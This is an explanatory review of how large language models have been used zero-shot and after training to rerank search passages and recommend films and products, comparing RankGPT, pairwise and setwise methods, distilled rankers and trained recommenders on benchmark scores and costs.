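*Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* introduced RankGPT, a listwise method that uses only text. The prompt contains the query, the numbered passages and an instruction to list the numbers from most to least relevant, without explanation. If the model writes [2] > [3] > [1], the program ranks passage 2 first, passage 3 second and passage 1 last.

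RankGPT uses a sliding window of 20 passages to stay within ChatGPT's input limit. The model first orders the passages in places 81 to 100. The window then moves up by 10, and the model orders the passages in places 71 to 90, which include the ten best from the previous window. This continues until the window covers places 1 to 20. Ranking 100 passages this way takes nine calls, although the paper reports ten.

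Because the windows overlap, a good passage can move from the bottom of the list to the top in one pass. If the model's preferences were perfectly consistent, the ten best passages so far would carry over into each new window, and the final top ten would be the ten the model ranks highest. The order further down would be less reliable, but nDCG@10 measures only the top ten.

The table compares RankGPT with BM25 and monoT5. MonoT5 is a supervised ranker with 3 billion parameters, trained on MS MARCO, a large set of web searches with labelled passages. TREC 2019 and 2020 use the same collection of passages, so those tests resemble monoT5's training data.

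| Ranker | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | Average of eight BEIR sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 50.58 | 47.96 | 43.42 |
| monoT5 (supervised) | 71.83 | 68.89 | 51.36 |
| RankGPT with GPT-3.5 | 65.80 | 62.91 | 49.37 |
| RankGPT with GPT-4 | 75.59 | 70.56 | 53.68 |

GPT-4 beat the supervised ranker in all three columns with no known training on relevance labels. To save money on BEIR, the team used GPT-4 to rerank only GPT-3.5's top 30 passages, so the last figure reflects both models. On TREC 2019, GPT-3.5 was nearly as good as GPT-4 at choosing the best passage, with an nDCG@1 of 82.2 against 82.6, so most of its deficit came from lower positions in the ranking.

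GPT-4 did not improve on BM25 everywhere. On Touché, where monoBERT had also done worse than BM25, it scored 38.6 and BM25 44.2.

Most other models of the time were much worse at this task. When reranking only the top 20 passages, GPT-4 scored 65.7, while Google's Flan-T5-XXL scored 50.3 and the open model Vicuna-13B scored 49.1, no better than BM25's original order.

### Incomplete lists and weaker languages

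RankGPT relies on the model to write a complete list, with every number appearing once. The team counted what went wrong across the 97 queries of TREC 2019 and 2020:

| Model | Passages left out | Passages repeated | Refusals to rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 280 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 153 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

When the model refused, it replied, for instance, that none of the passages was directly relevant. When a model left passages out, the program added them at the end in their original order.

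The 280 omissions amount to less than 2% of the roughly 17,500 places to fill, based on nine windows of 20 passages for each of 97 queries. They can't explain all of the gap between text-davinci-003, which scored 61.5 on TREC 2019, and GPT-4. Text-davinci-003 was also less consistent. The team compared how each model ordered the same passages in two successive windows, using a measure of overlap that gives most weight to the top of the ranking. On a scale of 0 to 100, text-davinci-003 scored 72.3, GPT-3.5 81.5 and GPT-4 82.1.

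Smaller models did worse. When Qin and colleagues gave the RankGPT prompt to Flan-UL2, they could use very few of its answers. The model wrote only one number, listed the passages in numerical order, or produced text that the program could not interpret.

Results also varied by language. The team tested RankGPT on 100 questions in each of ten languages, again with GPT-4 reranking GPT-3.5's top 30. GPT-4 averaged 62.9, compared with 60.3 for mmarcoCE, a ranker trained on machine translations of MS MARCO. But it fell behind in three languages:

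| Language | BM25 | mmarcoCE (supervised) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 45.6 | 66.0 | 53.1 | 64.4 |
| Telugu | 37.1 | 68.9 | 51.7 | 62.2 |
| Thai | 44.6 | 68.4 | 55.6 | 63.4 |
| Swahili | 45.2 | 60.3 | 62.4 | 67.7 |

The researchers offered two explanations. GPT-4 may have been worse at these languages, and text in them takes up more tokens, so the program had to cut more off each passage to fit the prompt. The results for Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet, show that having relatively little text online did not always cause a problem. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and it tested models from 2023.

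### Comparing documents two at a time

Qin and colleagues, at Google, thought that models struggled because scoring and listing were both too hard, and that comparing two passages would be easier. Their pairwise prompt gives the model a query and two passages, labelled A and B, and asks which is more relevant. In one example, the query is "what the best way to get clothes white". One passage says that taxis are the best way to get around Puerto Rico at night and that tourists should look for the white ones. The other explains how to stop white clothes turning yellow. BM25 had retrieved both because they contain several of the query's words, but Flan-UL2 chose the one about clothes with near certainty.

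Since a model may favour whichever passage comes first, the program asks about each pair twice, with the passages swapped the second time. If both answers pick the same passage, that passage gets a point. If the answers conflict, each passage gets half a point. The score of document $d_i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{1}(d_i > d_j) + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbb{1}(d_i = d_j),$$

where $d_i > d_j$ means that $d_i$ won both times and $d_i = d_j$ that the answers conflicted.

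For example, a model might compare documents A, B and C in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. It picks A over B and B over C both times, but its choice between A and C changes with the order. A scores 1.5 points, 1 for beating B and 0.5 for its split with C. B scores 1 for beating C, and C scores 0.5 for its split with A. The ranking is A, B, C. If two documents have the same score, the program keeps them in BM25's order.

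Calibration is no longer a problem, because the model sees both passages in the same prompt. The format is also easy to follow, and only about 0.02% of the answers were malformed.

When it compared all pairs of documents, Flan-UL2 scored 72.42 on TREC 2019, above GPT-3.5 with RankGPT and slightly above the supervised monoT5. On TREC 2020 it scored 70.68, about the same as GPT-4. Flan-T5-XL, with only 3 billion parameters, scored 69.75 on TREC 2019. Both models were openly available, and researchers could run them on their own machines. Until then, GPT-4 had been the only language model to beat strong supervised rankers.

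The drawback of pairwise ranking is the number of calls. A list of $N$ documents has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair needs two calls, so 100 documents require $100 \times 99 = 9{,}900$ calls per query. Pointwise ranking takes 100, and RankGPT takes nine, though its prompts are much longer. All 9,900 calls can run at the same time, but that doesn't reduce their total cost.

### Sorting and sliding

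Qin and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the number of comparisons. One uses heapsort, a standard algorithm that sorts a list by comparing two items at a time. The number of comparisons then grows in proportion to $N \log N$ rather than $N^2$. For 100 documents, $N \log_2 N$ is about 660, compared with 4,950 pairs. Heapsort can skip comparisons because it treats A as better than C whenever A beats B and B beats C. A language model's preferences need not follow that rule, as the three-document example shows, and one wrong answer can put a document in the wrong part of the list.

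The other works like one step of bubble sort. The program starts at the bottom of BM25's list and compares the last two documents, swapping them if the model picks the lower one. It then compares the document now in the higher position with the next one up, and so on to the top. One pass takes 99 comparisons and moves the model's top choice to first place. A second pass moves the next choice to second place, so ten passes are enough to fill the top ten. They take at most 1,980 calls, a fifth of the number needed to compare all pairs.

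On TREC 2019, one pass gave an nDCG@1 of 78.3 but an nDCG@10 of only 57.6, because most of the top ten still came from BM25. Ten passes raised nDCG@10 to 72.7. The table shows Flan-UL2's results with each method.

| Method | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | Average of seven BEIR sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, query likelihood | 58.95 | 60.02 | 45.68 |
| Pointwise, yes or no | 64.61 | 65.39 | 45.24 |
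| Pairwise, all pairs | 72.42 | 70.68 | 52.78 |
| Pairwise, heapsort | 71.88 | 69.43 | 49.79 |
| Pairwise, ten sliding passes | 72.65 | 70.46 | 53.55 |

The model and candidates are the same in every row, so this is good evidence that the comparisons themselves improve the ranking. Ten passes of the sliding method did better on BEIR than comparing every pair, even though comparing every pair uses more information. The difference comes from Touché, where all-pairs ranking scored 29.7, the sliding method 37.9 and BM25 44.2. On the other six sets, all-pairs ranking was slightly ahead, with an average of 56.6 against 56.2. The sliding method probably did better on Touché because it kept more of BM25's order, which was better than the model's on that set.

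### Training small rankers on a large model's rankings

Another way to save computation is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The RankGPT team took 10,000 queries from MS MARCO, retrieved 20 passages for each with BM25 and had GPT-3.5 rank them, at a cost of about $40. They then trained a 435-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, to score single passages in a way that reproduced those rankings. If $r_i$ is the place GPT-3.5 gave to passage $i$ and $s_i$ is the small model's score, training minimises

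$$\sum_{r_i < r_j} \log\big(1 + e^{\,s_j - s_i}\big),$$

which is small when the passages that GPT-3.5 ranked higher also get higher scores. (The paper prints the difference the other way round, which would teach the model the reverse order.)

The small model outperformed its teacher, GPT-3.5, scoring 70.7 to 65.8 on TREC 2019 and averaging 53.0 to 49.4 on BEIR. The researchers suggested that the small model was more stable than GPT-3.5, whose rankings contained many erratic mistakes.

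They also trained the same network on MS MARCO's human labels. That version scored almost as well on TREC 2019, with 68.9, but averaged only 42.6 on BEIR, slightly below BM25. GPT-3.5's rankings order all 20 passages, whereas the MS MARCO labels miss many relevant ones, which may be why what the model learned from the rankings carried over to other kinds of search. Even when trained on just 1,000 queries, the distilled model beat the much larger monoT5 on BEIR.

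Other groups distilled larger listwise rankers. RankZephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, learned from GPT-4's rankings. It scored 74.2 on TREC 2019, little more than a point below GPT-4, in *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025). Such models need few or no human labels, but they are no longer zero-shot rankers because their developers trained them to rank.

### What a ranking costs

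In 2023, RankGPT cost about $0.60 per query with GPT-4 and took around half a minute. With GPT-3.5, it cost $0.04 and took 11 seconds. Using GPT-4 to rerank only GPT-3.5's top 30 documents gave most of GPT-4's benefit for about $0.14 per query. This combination scored 73.6 on TREC 2019, about two points below GPT-4 alone.

Prices have fallen a lot since then. In tests by Ebrahimi and colleagues, grading 100 passages with GPT-4o-mini cost about one cent per query but still took 17 seconds. They also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. It took 0.7 seconds and cost a fifth of a cent per query. Jev scored 70.7 on TREC 2019, compared with 74.8 for GPT-4o-mini, and the gap was wider on questions that required more reasoning. Jev's vendor has not disclosed how the model is built or what data it was trained on.

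RankGPT's delay comes mostly from running its nine calls one after another. In *Deal With It*, Clavié, Shandilya and colleagues (2026) reduced the process to two rounds. They split the 100 passages into five groups of 20, had the model rank all the groups at the same time, and sent the top four from each group to a final call.

How the passages are grouped affects the results. If the first group contains BM25's top 20, it probably holds more than four of the ten best passages, and any beyond four drop out. Clavié and colleagues instead dealt the passages out like cards, with BM25's top-ranked passage going to the first group, the second-ranked to the second group, and so on. Each group then held exactly four of BM25's top 20. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, dealing averaged 57.6 over ten test sets, compared with 54.9 for consecutive blocks and 57.9 for RankGPT's sliding window. With an open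 model on the researchers' own hardware, dealing took 2.9 seconds per query, compared with 10.6 for the sliding window.

A method that makes fewer calls to the model does not always use less computation. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied setwise ranking, which falls between pairwise and listwise. The model reads several passages and picks only the best, and a sorting algorithm builds the ranking from these choices. When the model read three passages at a time and heapsort was the sorting algorithm, finding the top ten took an average of 123 calls, 69,000 tokens and 24 seconds per query across nine open models.

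Li and colleagues' own method shows the model all the remaining passages in each call and asks for both the best and the worst. It orders 100 passages in 50 calls, but all the rereading brings the total to 255,000 tokens and 42 seconds. It was also less accurate on average, with an nDCG@10 of 62.7 against 66.7 for groups of three. Most of the loss occurred in the smaller models. Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters fell only from 73.0 to 71.9.

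Ebrahimi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini choose the best of 100 passages in a single call. It scored 51.8 on TREC 2019, barely more than BM25. They concluded that listwise prompting is fragile, but their evidence mainly concerns very long lists. In the same study, RankZephyr ranked passages in windows of 20 and scored 73.1.

### Zero-shot and trained rankers in 2025 and 2026

On the standard tests, newer models rank hardly any better than GPT-4 did in 2023. On the ten test sets that Clavié and colleagues used in 2026, GPT-4's published scores average 57.6 and monoT5's average 55.2. The six models they compared using the card-dealing method scored between 56.7 and 58.5, and GPT-5.5 scored 57.8. The models wrote no reasoning before ranking in these tests. One of the six, Qwen3.8, has 27 billion parameters and published weights, so ranking this well no longer requires a commercial service.

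Many different models score within two points of each other, which suggests that the tests now limit the scores. Relevant passages that BM25 missed, or that the assessors never labelled, lower every reranker's score.

Zero-shot and trained rankers differ much more on less familiar kinds of search. The table gives some results from Ebrahimi and colleagues. MiniLM is a very small supervised ranker, and Qwen3-Reranker is a 0.6-billion-parameter language model trained for ranking. FiQA contains questions about finance, and ArguAna asks for counterarguments. The biology and earth science questions come from BRIGHT, a benchmark where recognising a relevant passage takes several steps of reasoning.

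| Ranker | TREC 2019 | FiQA | ArguAna | Biology | Earth science | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 49.7 | 23.6 | 40.1 | 18.1 | 28.1 | 0.08 |
| MiniLM | 73.2 | 34.7 | 41.7 | 11.8 | 18.6 | 0.13 |
| monoT5, 3 billion | 72.2 | 46.0 | 43.1 | 10.2 | 23.2 | 4.56 |
| Qwen3-Reranker | 70.1 | 39.7 | 68.5 | 16.9 | 27.6 | 1.88 |
| RankZephyr | 73.1 | 38.1 | 43.9 | 24.2 | 29.8 | 21.65 |
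| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot grades | 74.8 | 32.4 | 19.0 | 39.0 | 48.8 | 16.87 |

On ordinary web search, MiniLM came within two points of GPT-4o-mini and was about 130 times faster. The speed comparison is rough because the trained models ran on a local machine and GPT-4o-mini ran on OpenAI's servers. On biology and earth science, GPT-4o-mini was far ahead, while three of the four trained rankers did worse than BM25. GPT-4o-mini also beat all of the trained rankers on three of the other four BRIGHT sets. This may be partly because monoT5 and MiniLM read at most 512 tokens, and many of these passages are longer. But Qwen3-Reranker can read 8,192 tokens, and it did no better than BM25.

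ArguAna shows the opposite. The models were asked how well a passage answers the query, but the correct passage in ArguAna argues against the query. GPT-4o-mini may have followed this instruction and ranked counterarguments low. That can't be the whole explanation, since Jev scored 41.5 with the same instruction. A user who knew the task could rewrite the prompt, but Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test this.

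In 2025, Abdallah and colleagues compared 22 reranking methods. One test used 148 new queries with documents collected after April of that year. The trained rankers RankZephyr and monoT5 scored 62.7 and 60.8. RankGPT's prompt scored 54.2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained for ranking, and query likelihood with T0 scored 52.2. GPT-4o, a larger model, roughly matched the trained rankers, scoring about 62 when it ranked the passages zero-shot through a series of small tournaments.

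Fine-tuning helps small models most. *When Vision Meets Texts in Listwise Reranking* (2026) reports TREC 2019 scores for setwise rankers before and after fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 67.5 to 73.8, and a 3-billion-parameter model's rose from 37.1 to 73.4.

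## Ranking films and products for a user from their history

Unlike a search engine, which has a query to compare with each document, a recommender system often has only a record of what someone watched or bought, and it has to predict what that person will choose next. In 2023, Hou and colleagues tested whether a language model, usually GPT-3.5, could do this without training. It ranked films and video games far better than chance, but much worse than the best recommender trained on users' past choices. On films, it also did worse than a list of the most popular titles.

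### The prompt and the test

The prompt has three parts. The first lists the user's history from oldest to newest and begins "I've watched the following movies in the past in order". The second introduces the candidates with "Now there are 20 candidate movies that I can watch next". The third asks the model to rank them by how likely the user is to want to watch them next. The prompt gives only titles, so any other information the model uses about a film has to come from its training.

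Hou and colleagues also tried two variations. One adds a sentence naming the most recent film. The other adds a demonstration built from the user's own history. For example, it states that *Dead Presidents*, the last film, was the right recommendation after the earlier ones, then asks what should come next. They did not use other people's histories as examples, because those people's tastes may differ from the user's.

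The model replies in ordinary text, so a program searches the reply for the candidates' titles and ranks them in the order they appear. In about 3% of cases, GPT-3.5 named an item that was not on the list. The program can then query the model again or count the answer as wrong.

The film data came from MovieLens-1M, which has about a million ratings from 6,040 people. The other dataset, Games, has 389,718 Amazon reviews of video-game products. Any rating or review counted as a choice, so a film the user disliked could be the right answer.

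The team held back the last item in each user's history and mixed it with 19 random items. A good ranker should put the held-back item near the top. The tests covered all MovieLens users and 6,000 of the Games users, and the scores are averages of at least three runs.

### GPT-3.5 against chance, popularity and trained recommenders

The random baseline for 20 candidates is the average score over the 20 places where the right item could land:

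$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}.$$

The tables below show it, multiplied by 100, as the score for a random order.

Three of the systems in the comparison learned from the dataset itself. The simplest ranks items by popularity and gives every user the same order. BPRMF, a form of matrix factorisation, learns a list of numbers $p_u$ for each user and $q_i$ for each item, and scores the pair as $s_{ui} = p_u \cdot q_i$. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(s_{ui} - s_{uj})$, where $i$ is an item the user chose and $j$ is one the user did not, so chosen items end up with higher scores. SASRec uses the same type of neural network as a language model, but it takes only the IDs of the user's items, in order and without titles, and predicts the next one.

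| Ranker | MovieLens, nDCG@1 | MovieLens, nDCG@10 | Games, nDCG@1 | Games, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 5.0 | 22.7 | 5.0 | 22.7 |
| UniSRec, pretrained on other data | 7.4 | 26.7 | 19.0 | 40.7 |
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | 18.3 | 42.85 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| GPT-3.5, latest item named | 19.6 | 44.2 | 34.0 | 53.5 |
| GPT-3.5, example from the user's history | 21.8 | 45.83 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
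| Popularity | 22.9 | 52.33 | 28.4 | 53.0 |
| BPRMF | 34.6 | 64.3 | 44.9 | 66.3 |
| SASRec | 61.4 | 78.89 | 56.9 | 75.9 |

GPT-3.5 clearly outperformed UniSRec, a recommender trained on other datasets and also new to these. GPT-3.5's knowledge of films probably explains much of the gap on MovieLens, where it is hard to tell from titles alone which films are alike. MovieLens is also a well-known public dataset, so GPT-3.5's training data may have included parts of it.

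Popularity was a strong baseline partly because the team chose the other 19 items at random. Most films in a catalogue have few viewers, so a random selection is mainly obscure, while the film someone watched tends to be well known. A ranker can therefore do well without any information about the user. GPT-3.5 did no better than popularity on MovieLens, even with the best prompt, and only slightly better on Games.

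Hou and colleagues wrote that they aimed to show the potential of pretrained models rather than to surpass conventional recommenders. One such recommender, SASRec, put the right film first for 61% of users, compared with 22% for GPT-3.5 with its best prompt.

They also compared several language models on a sample of 200 users, using the prompt that names the latest item:

| Model | MovieLens, nDCG@1 | MovieLens, nDCG@10 | MovieLens, nDCG@20 | Games, nDCG@10 | Games, nDCG@20 |
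|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 5.0 | 22.7 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 35.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.0 | 23.1 | 31.5 | 21.7 | 28.7 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.5 | 22.6 | 33.4 | 24.3 | 31.2 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 8.0 | 31.2 | 34.5 | 37.8 | 42.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.3 | 48.8 | 53.7 | 50.3 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4 | 15.5 | 46.7 | 48.4 | 62.9 | 65.3 |

The two small open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, were close to random. Their nDCG@20 was below chance, which is possible because they could leave candidates out of their rankings. The right item scores $1/\log_2 21$, or 0.23, in last place but nothing if it is missing. Incomplete lists also explain how LLaMA-2-70B could be well above chance on MovieLens at $k=10$ and slightly below it at $k=20$. Its scores at different values of $k$ imply that the right film was missing from at least 12% of its lists.

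GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on Games but no better on MovieLens. The sample of 200 is too small to support firm conclusions. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 put the right game first for 23.8% of users in the sample but 34.0% of the 6,000 users in the main test.

### What the model took from the history

Hou and colleagues altered users' histories to find out how GPT-3.5 used them. Replacing the items with random ones made the rankings worse, so the model was using information about what the user had chosen. Shuffling the real items hardly changed the scores, so the model apparently made little use of their order.

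The team varied the number of recent items in the prompt from 5 to 50 and found that longer histories made the rankings worse. They suggested that the model gives every item equal weight, so older choices together outweigh recent ones. This would explain both findings, but the experiment did not test it directly. A long list might also make the prompt harder to follow for other reasons.

Naming the latest item raised nDCG@10 by 1.4 points on MovieLens and 2.9 on Games. Adding an example made from the user's own history raised it by 3.0 and 2.5. Hou and colleagues concluded that such prompts can trigger a model to perceive the order of the history. A simpler explanation is that the prompts identified the most useful item and stated that it came last, so the model didn't have to infer this from the order. Researchers could test this by shuffling the earlier items while still naming the latest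 one. If the scores stayed the same, the model would still not be using the rest of the order.

Ignoring the order of items in a user's history is a serious fault only if the order contains a lot of information. On MovieLens it probably does, since SASRec, which uses the order, scored 14.6 points higher than BPRMF, which does not. The two systems also differ in other ways, so order may not account for the whole gap.

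Order mattered much less on another set of video-game purchases. In *Reasoning to Rank*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) shuffled the histories they gave to trained recommenders, and SASRec's average nDCG@10 went from 29.7 to 29.6. Users in their dataset average only 3.4 purchases each, so there is little order to disrupt. Shuffling also left the average almost unchanged for their own system, R2Rank, a small language model trained to recommend, but its scores varied much more between shuffles than SASRec's did. Order can therefore affect a model, though not in a useful way, even when shuffling barely changes its average score.

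Training also seems to help language models use longer histories. On data from an advertising platform, R2Rank's rankings improved steadily as Zheng and colleagues gave it more of each user's recent history. DeepSeek-R1, which they had not trained for the task, benefited less clearly.

### Popular items

Hou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 favoured popular items because they appear more often in the web pages in its training data. They could not count those mentions, so they measured popularity by how often each item appeared in the recommendation dataset instead. They then averaged this score at each position in the model's rankings and found that popular items tended to rank higher.

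The held-back items were more popular than the random ones, so even a perfect ranking would put popular items at the top. A model that does the same is therefore not necessarily biased towards popularity. A test in which all the wrong candidates were popular gives better evidence. On MovieLens, GPT-3.5 ranked poorly when the wrong candidates came from the popularity list or from BPRMF, which suggests that it had relied heavily on popularity to identify the held-back film.

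When given a shorter history, the model ranked less popular items first. Hou and colleagues took this as a sign that it was relying more on the user's own tastes. Shorter histories also made the rankings more accurate, so on this evidence reducing the bias toward popular items did not reduce accuracy.

Trained recommenders can favour popular items even more strongly than language models do. Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation*, had many systems choose ten films from the same 250 candidates, based on conversations in which people had asked for recommendations. They measured a film's popularity by how often it appeared in the training data. The films chosen by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an average popularity of 42.8, compared with 60.0 for EASE, the most accurate trained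 recommender in the test, and 68.0 for SASRec. Claude's choices were also more accurate than those of either recommender, so it was not simply choosing obscure films at random.

### Candidates chosen by other systems

Random candidates are easier to rule out than the ones a real recommender must choose between. Hou and colleagues therefore ran a harder test with candidates from seven retrieval systems. Some of these matched items by similar text, while others, including BPRMF and SASRec, were trained on users' choices. The researchers combined the top three items from each system into a list of 21.

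For this test, the prompt included only the five latest items from the user's history and identified the most recent one. A candidate's position in the prompt affected its rank, so the team had GPT-3.5 rank each list three times in shuffled orders and merged the results.

The researchers did not add the right item to the list if all seven systems had missed it, which is why the scores are so low. SASRec's results imply that the right film was on the list for only about 16 to 22% of MovieLens users.

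| Ranker | MovieLens, nDCG@1 | MovieLens, nDCG@5 | MovieLens, nDCG@10 | Games, nDCG@1 | Games, nDCG@5 | Games, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 0.08 | 1.20 | 4.13 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 2.27 |
| BPRMF | 0.26 | 1.69 | 4.41 | 0.55 | 1.98 | 2.96 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.74 | 5.22 | 6.91 | 0.90 | 2.26 | 2.80 |
| SASRec | 3.76 | 9.79 | 10.45 | 1.33 | 3.55 | 4.02 |

GPT-3.5 came second to SASRec on six of the eight measures when nDCG@20 is included. Hou and colleagues wrote that it beat popularity and BPRMF, although those two had learned from the target datasets. This is true at every cut-off on MovieLens, but on Games GPT-3.5 was ahead of BPRMF only at $k=1$ and $k=5$. It was slightly behind at $k=10$ and $k=20$, where the scores were 3.08 and 3.19.

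The test also put BPRMF and the popularity ranking at a disadvantage. Each had supplied three of the candidates, and a system that ranks items by the same scores it used to retrieve them will put its own three choices first. BPRMF could therefore rank the right film first only if that film had been its top choice from the whole catalogue. GPT-3.5 had supplied no candidates, so it could choose good suggestions from SASRec and the other systems without ranking its own wrong choices above them. Its lead on MovieLens shows that it was useful for combining several systems' suggestions, but is weaker evidence that it was better than BPRMF at predicting what people like.

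SASRec was under the same constraint and still came first everywhere. Its own suggestions were simply better.

### Other early studies

A month before Hou and colleagues, Wang and Lim (2023), in *Zero-Shot Next-Item Recommendation using Large Pretrained Language Models*, tried more elaborate prompting on MovieLens 100K, a smaller film dataset. Their candidates were the most popular films among people who had watched many of the same films as the user. In response to three successive prompts, GPT-3 summarised the user's preferences, chose the films in the history that best represented them, and recommended ten candidates similar to those films.

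The right film was among the ten for 11.9% of users, compared with 5.2% for a popularity ranking and 12.4% for SASRec. The dataset had 944 users, so the gap to SASRec was only about five people.

Most of the improvement came from the candidate list. Without a list, GPT-3 included the right film for only 3.0% of users. With the list and a simple prompt, it did so for 10.7%, and the other steps added little more than a percentage point. Wang and Lim also tried picking ten candidates at random, which appears to have included the right film for 9.5% of users, so GPT-3 was only modestly better than chance at choosing from the list. The list came from other users' viewing records, so the method depended on the same kind of data that trained recommenders use.

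ChatGPT outperformed other language models of the time on four recommendation datasets, whether the prompts were pointwise, pairwise or listwise. Listwise prompts gave the best balance of accuracy and cost. In *Is ChatGPT a Good Recommender?*, Liu (2023) tested ChatGPT on five tasks involving Amazon beauty products, including predicting ratings and explaining recommendations. The results were promising on some tasks and close to the baselines on others.

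In *Do LLMs Understand User Preferences?*, Kang, Ni and colleagues at Google (2023) had language models predict a user's rating of an item from 1 to 5 instead of ranking several items. They gave the models up to ten of the user's past ratings, with titles and genres or categories. One of their measures, AUC, is the probability that an item with a real rating of 4 or 5 gets a higher prediction than an item with a lower rating. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

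| Method | MovieLens, AUC | Amazon books, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| text-davinci-003, zero-shot | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Flan-U-PaLM (540 billion parameters), zero-shot | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| The item's average rating | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| The user's average past rating | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Best trained recommender | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, fine-tuned on ratings | 0.80 | 0.83 |

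The zero-shot models did about as well as simple averages, and only those with more than 100 billion parameters made reasonable predictions. Kang and colleagues concluded that zero-shot models lag behind trained recommenders. They did lag behind the best trained system, but on books Flan-U-PaLM matched matrix factorisation. Fine-tuning closed the gap with only a small fraction of the training data. Kang and colleagues suggested that the zero-shot models lacked information about the particular dataset, since the same film can have different average ratings on different websites.

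AUC reveals little here about how well a method ranks items for one user. Predicting a user's average past rating gives all of that user's candidate books the same score, so it cannot rank them. Yet this method matched the best trained recommender's AUC on books, because AUC compares predictions across users and the average identifies which users give high ratings.

Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, tested eight models on three datasets and found that giving them reviews the user had written significantly improved their rating predictions. The results were comparable to those of matrix factorisation. Predictions also improved when the model first wrote the review that the user might give the new item.

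### Comparisons with trained recommenders in 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons have reached very different results, partly because they used different trained systems. *Can LLMs Recommend as well as Modern RecSys?* (Vasile, Bompaire and colleagues, 2025) cites several of them. Movin and Hauff found that GPT-4 came within 3% of a trained ranker at predicting clicks on songs. Narwariya and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model retrieved 16 to 67% fewer of the right Amazon products than trained systems. Gao and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-13B beat the best trained reranker by 2.5 to 8.5% on films and videos, but that reranker was an older design.

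In *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking*, Lyu and Xia (2026) tested much newer language models on Amazon films, video games and books. They trained SASRec on each dataset and kept only users whose next purchase was among its top 200 suggestions. Each candidate list contained that purchase and SASRec's highest-ranked other items, in random order. The language models received descriptions of the user's last ten items and of every candidate.

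OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol had the highest nDCG@10 in all 12 combinations of dataset and list length, but the results for short lists exaggerate its advantage. With 20 candidates, SASRec scored between 8 and 10, while a random order would score 22.7. SASRec scored so low because the 19 wrong items were the ones it had ranked highest. If it had originally ranked the right item 60th, for example, all 19 would be above that item, putting it last.

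With 200 candidates, the list is exactly SASRec's top 200, so this is a fairer test of whether a language model can improve on SASRec's order. The table shows nDCG@10 for these lists. Jev is the commercial model that returns probabilities without writing text.

| Ranker | Films and TV | Video games | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| SASRec | 9.6 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| DCNv2, another trained recommender | 7.5 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
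| Qwen2.5 7B, one item at a time | 5.9 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4.3 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Jev | 7.7 | 10.7 | 15.2 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 9.9 | 12.2 | 18.3 |

GPT-6-Sol scored more than twice as high as SASRec on books and 50% higher on games, but the two were level on films. GPT-6-Luna, from the same family, did worse than SASRec on all three. GPT-6-Sol took 6 to 9 seconds per user, while Jev took less than a third of a second.

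This looks like a reversal of the 2023 result, but better language models may not be the only cause. SASRec learns about an item from the people who chose it, and MovieLens-1M has about 270 ratings per film. Lyu and Xia's datasets have only about 38 interactions per film, 32 per game and 19 per book. GPT-6-Sol's advantage grew as the number of interactions per item fell. Three datasets are too few to establish the pattern, but it makes sense because a language model can read the description of a book that hardly anyone has bought.

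The models in the study also received more text than Hou and colleagues had given GPT-3.5. *Give Users the Wheel* (2026) reports that general-purpose models without further training, including DeepSeek-V3, still had limited ability to rank films on MovieLens-1M itself.

Zheng and colleagues' results also suggest that language models help most with unfamiliar items. They used the same design as Hou and colleagues, with one right item and 19 wrong ones, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with SASRec. The table shows how often each ranker put the right item first.

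| Ranker | Musical instruments | Films and TV | Video games | Advertising platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 25.7% | 10.7% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, not trained for the task | 19.8% | 18.2% | 18.4% | 29.2% |
| R2Rank, 3 billion parameters | 27.9% | 33.8% | 33.0% | 52.4% |

On the advertising platform, 56% of the correct items had never appeared in the training data. SASRec had no record of anyone choosing them and did little better than the 5% expected by chance, while DeepSeek-R1 could still use their descriptions.

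These results contain errors, so the exact figures need caution. For DeepSeek-R1 on video games, the paper reports nDCG@1, @5 and @10 scores of 18.4, 31.7 and 56.1. With one correct item per list, those scores would require the item to be in the top ten for about 108% of users, which is impossible.

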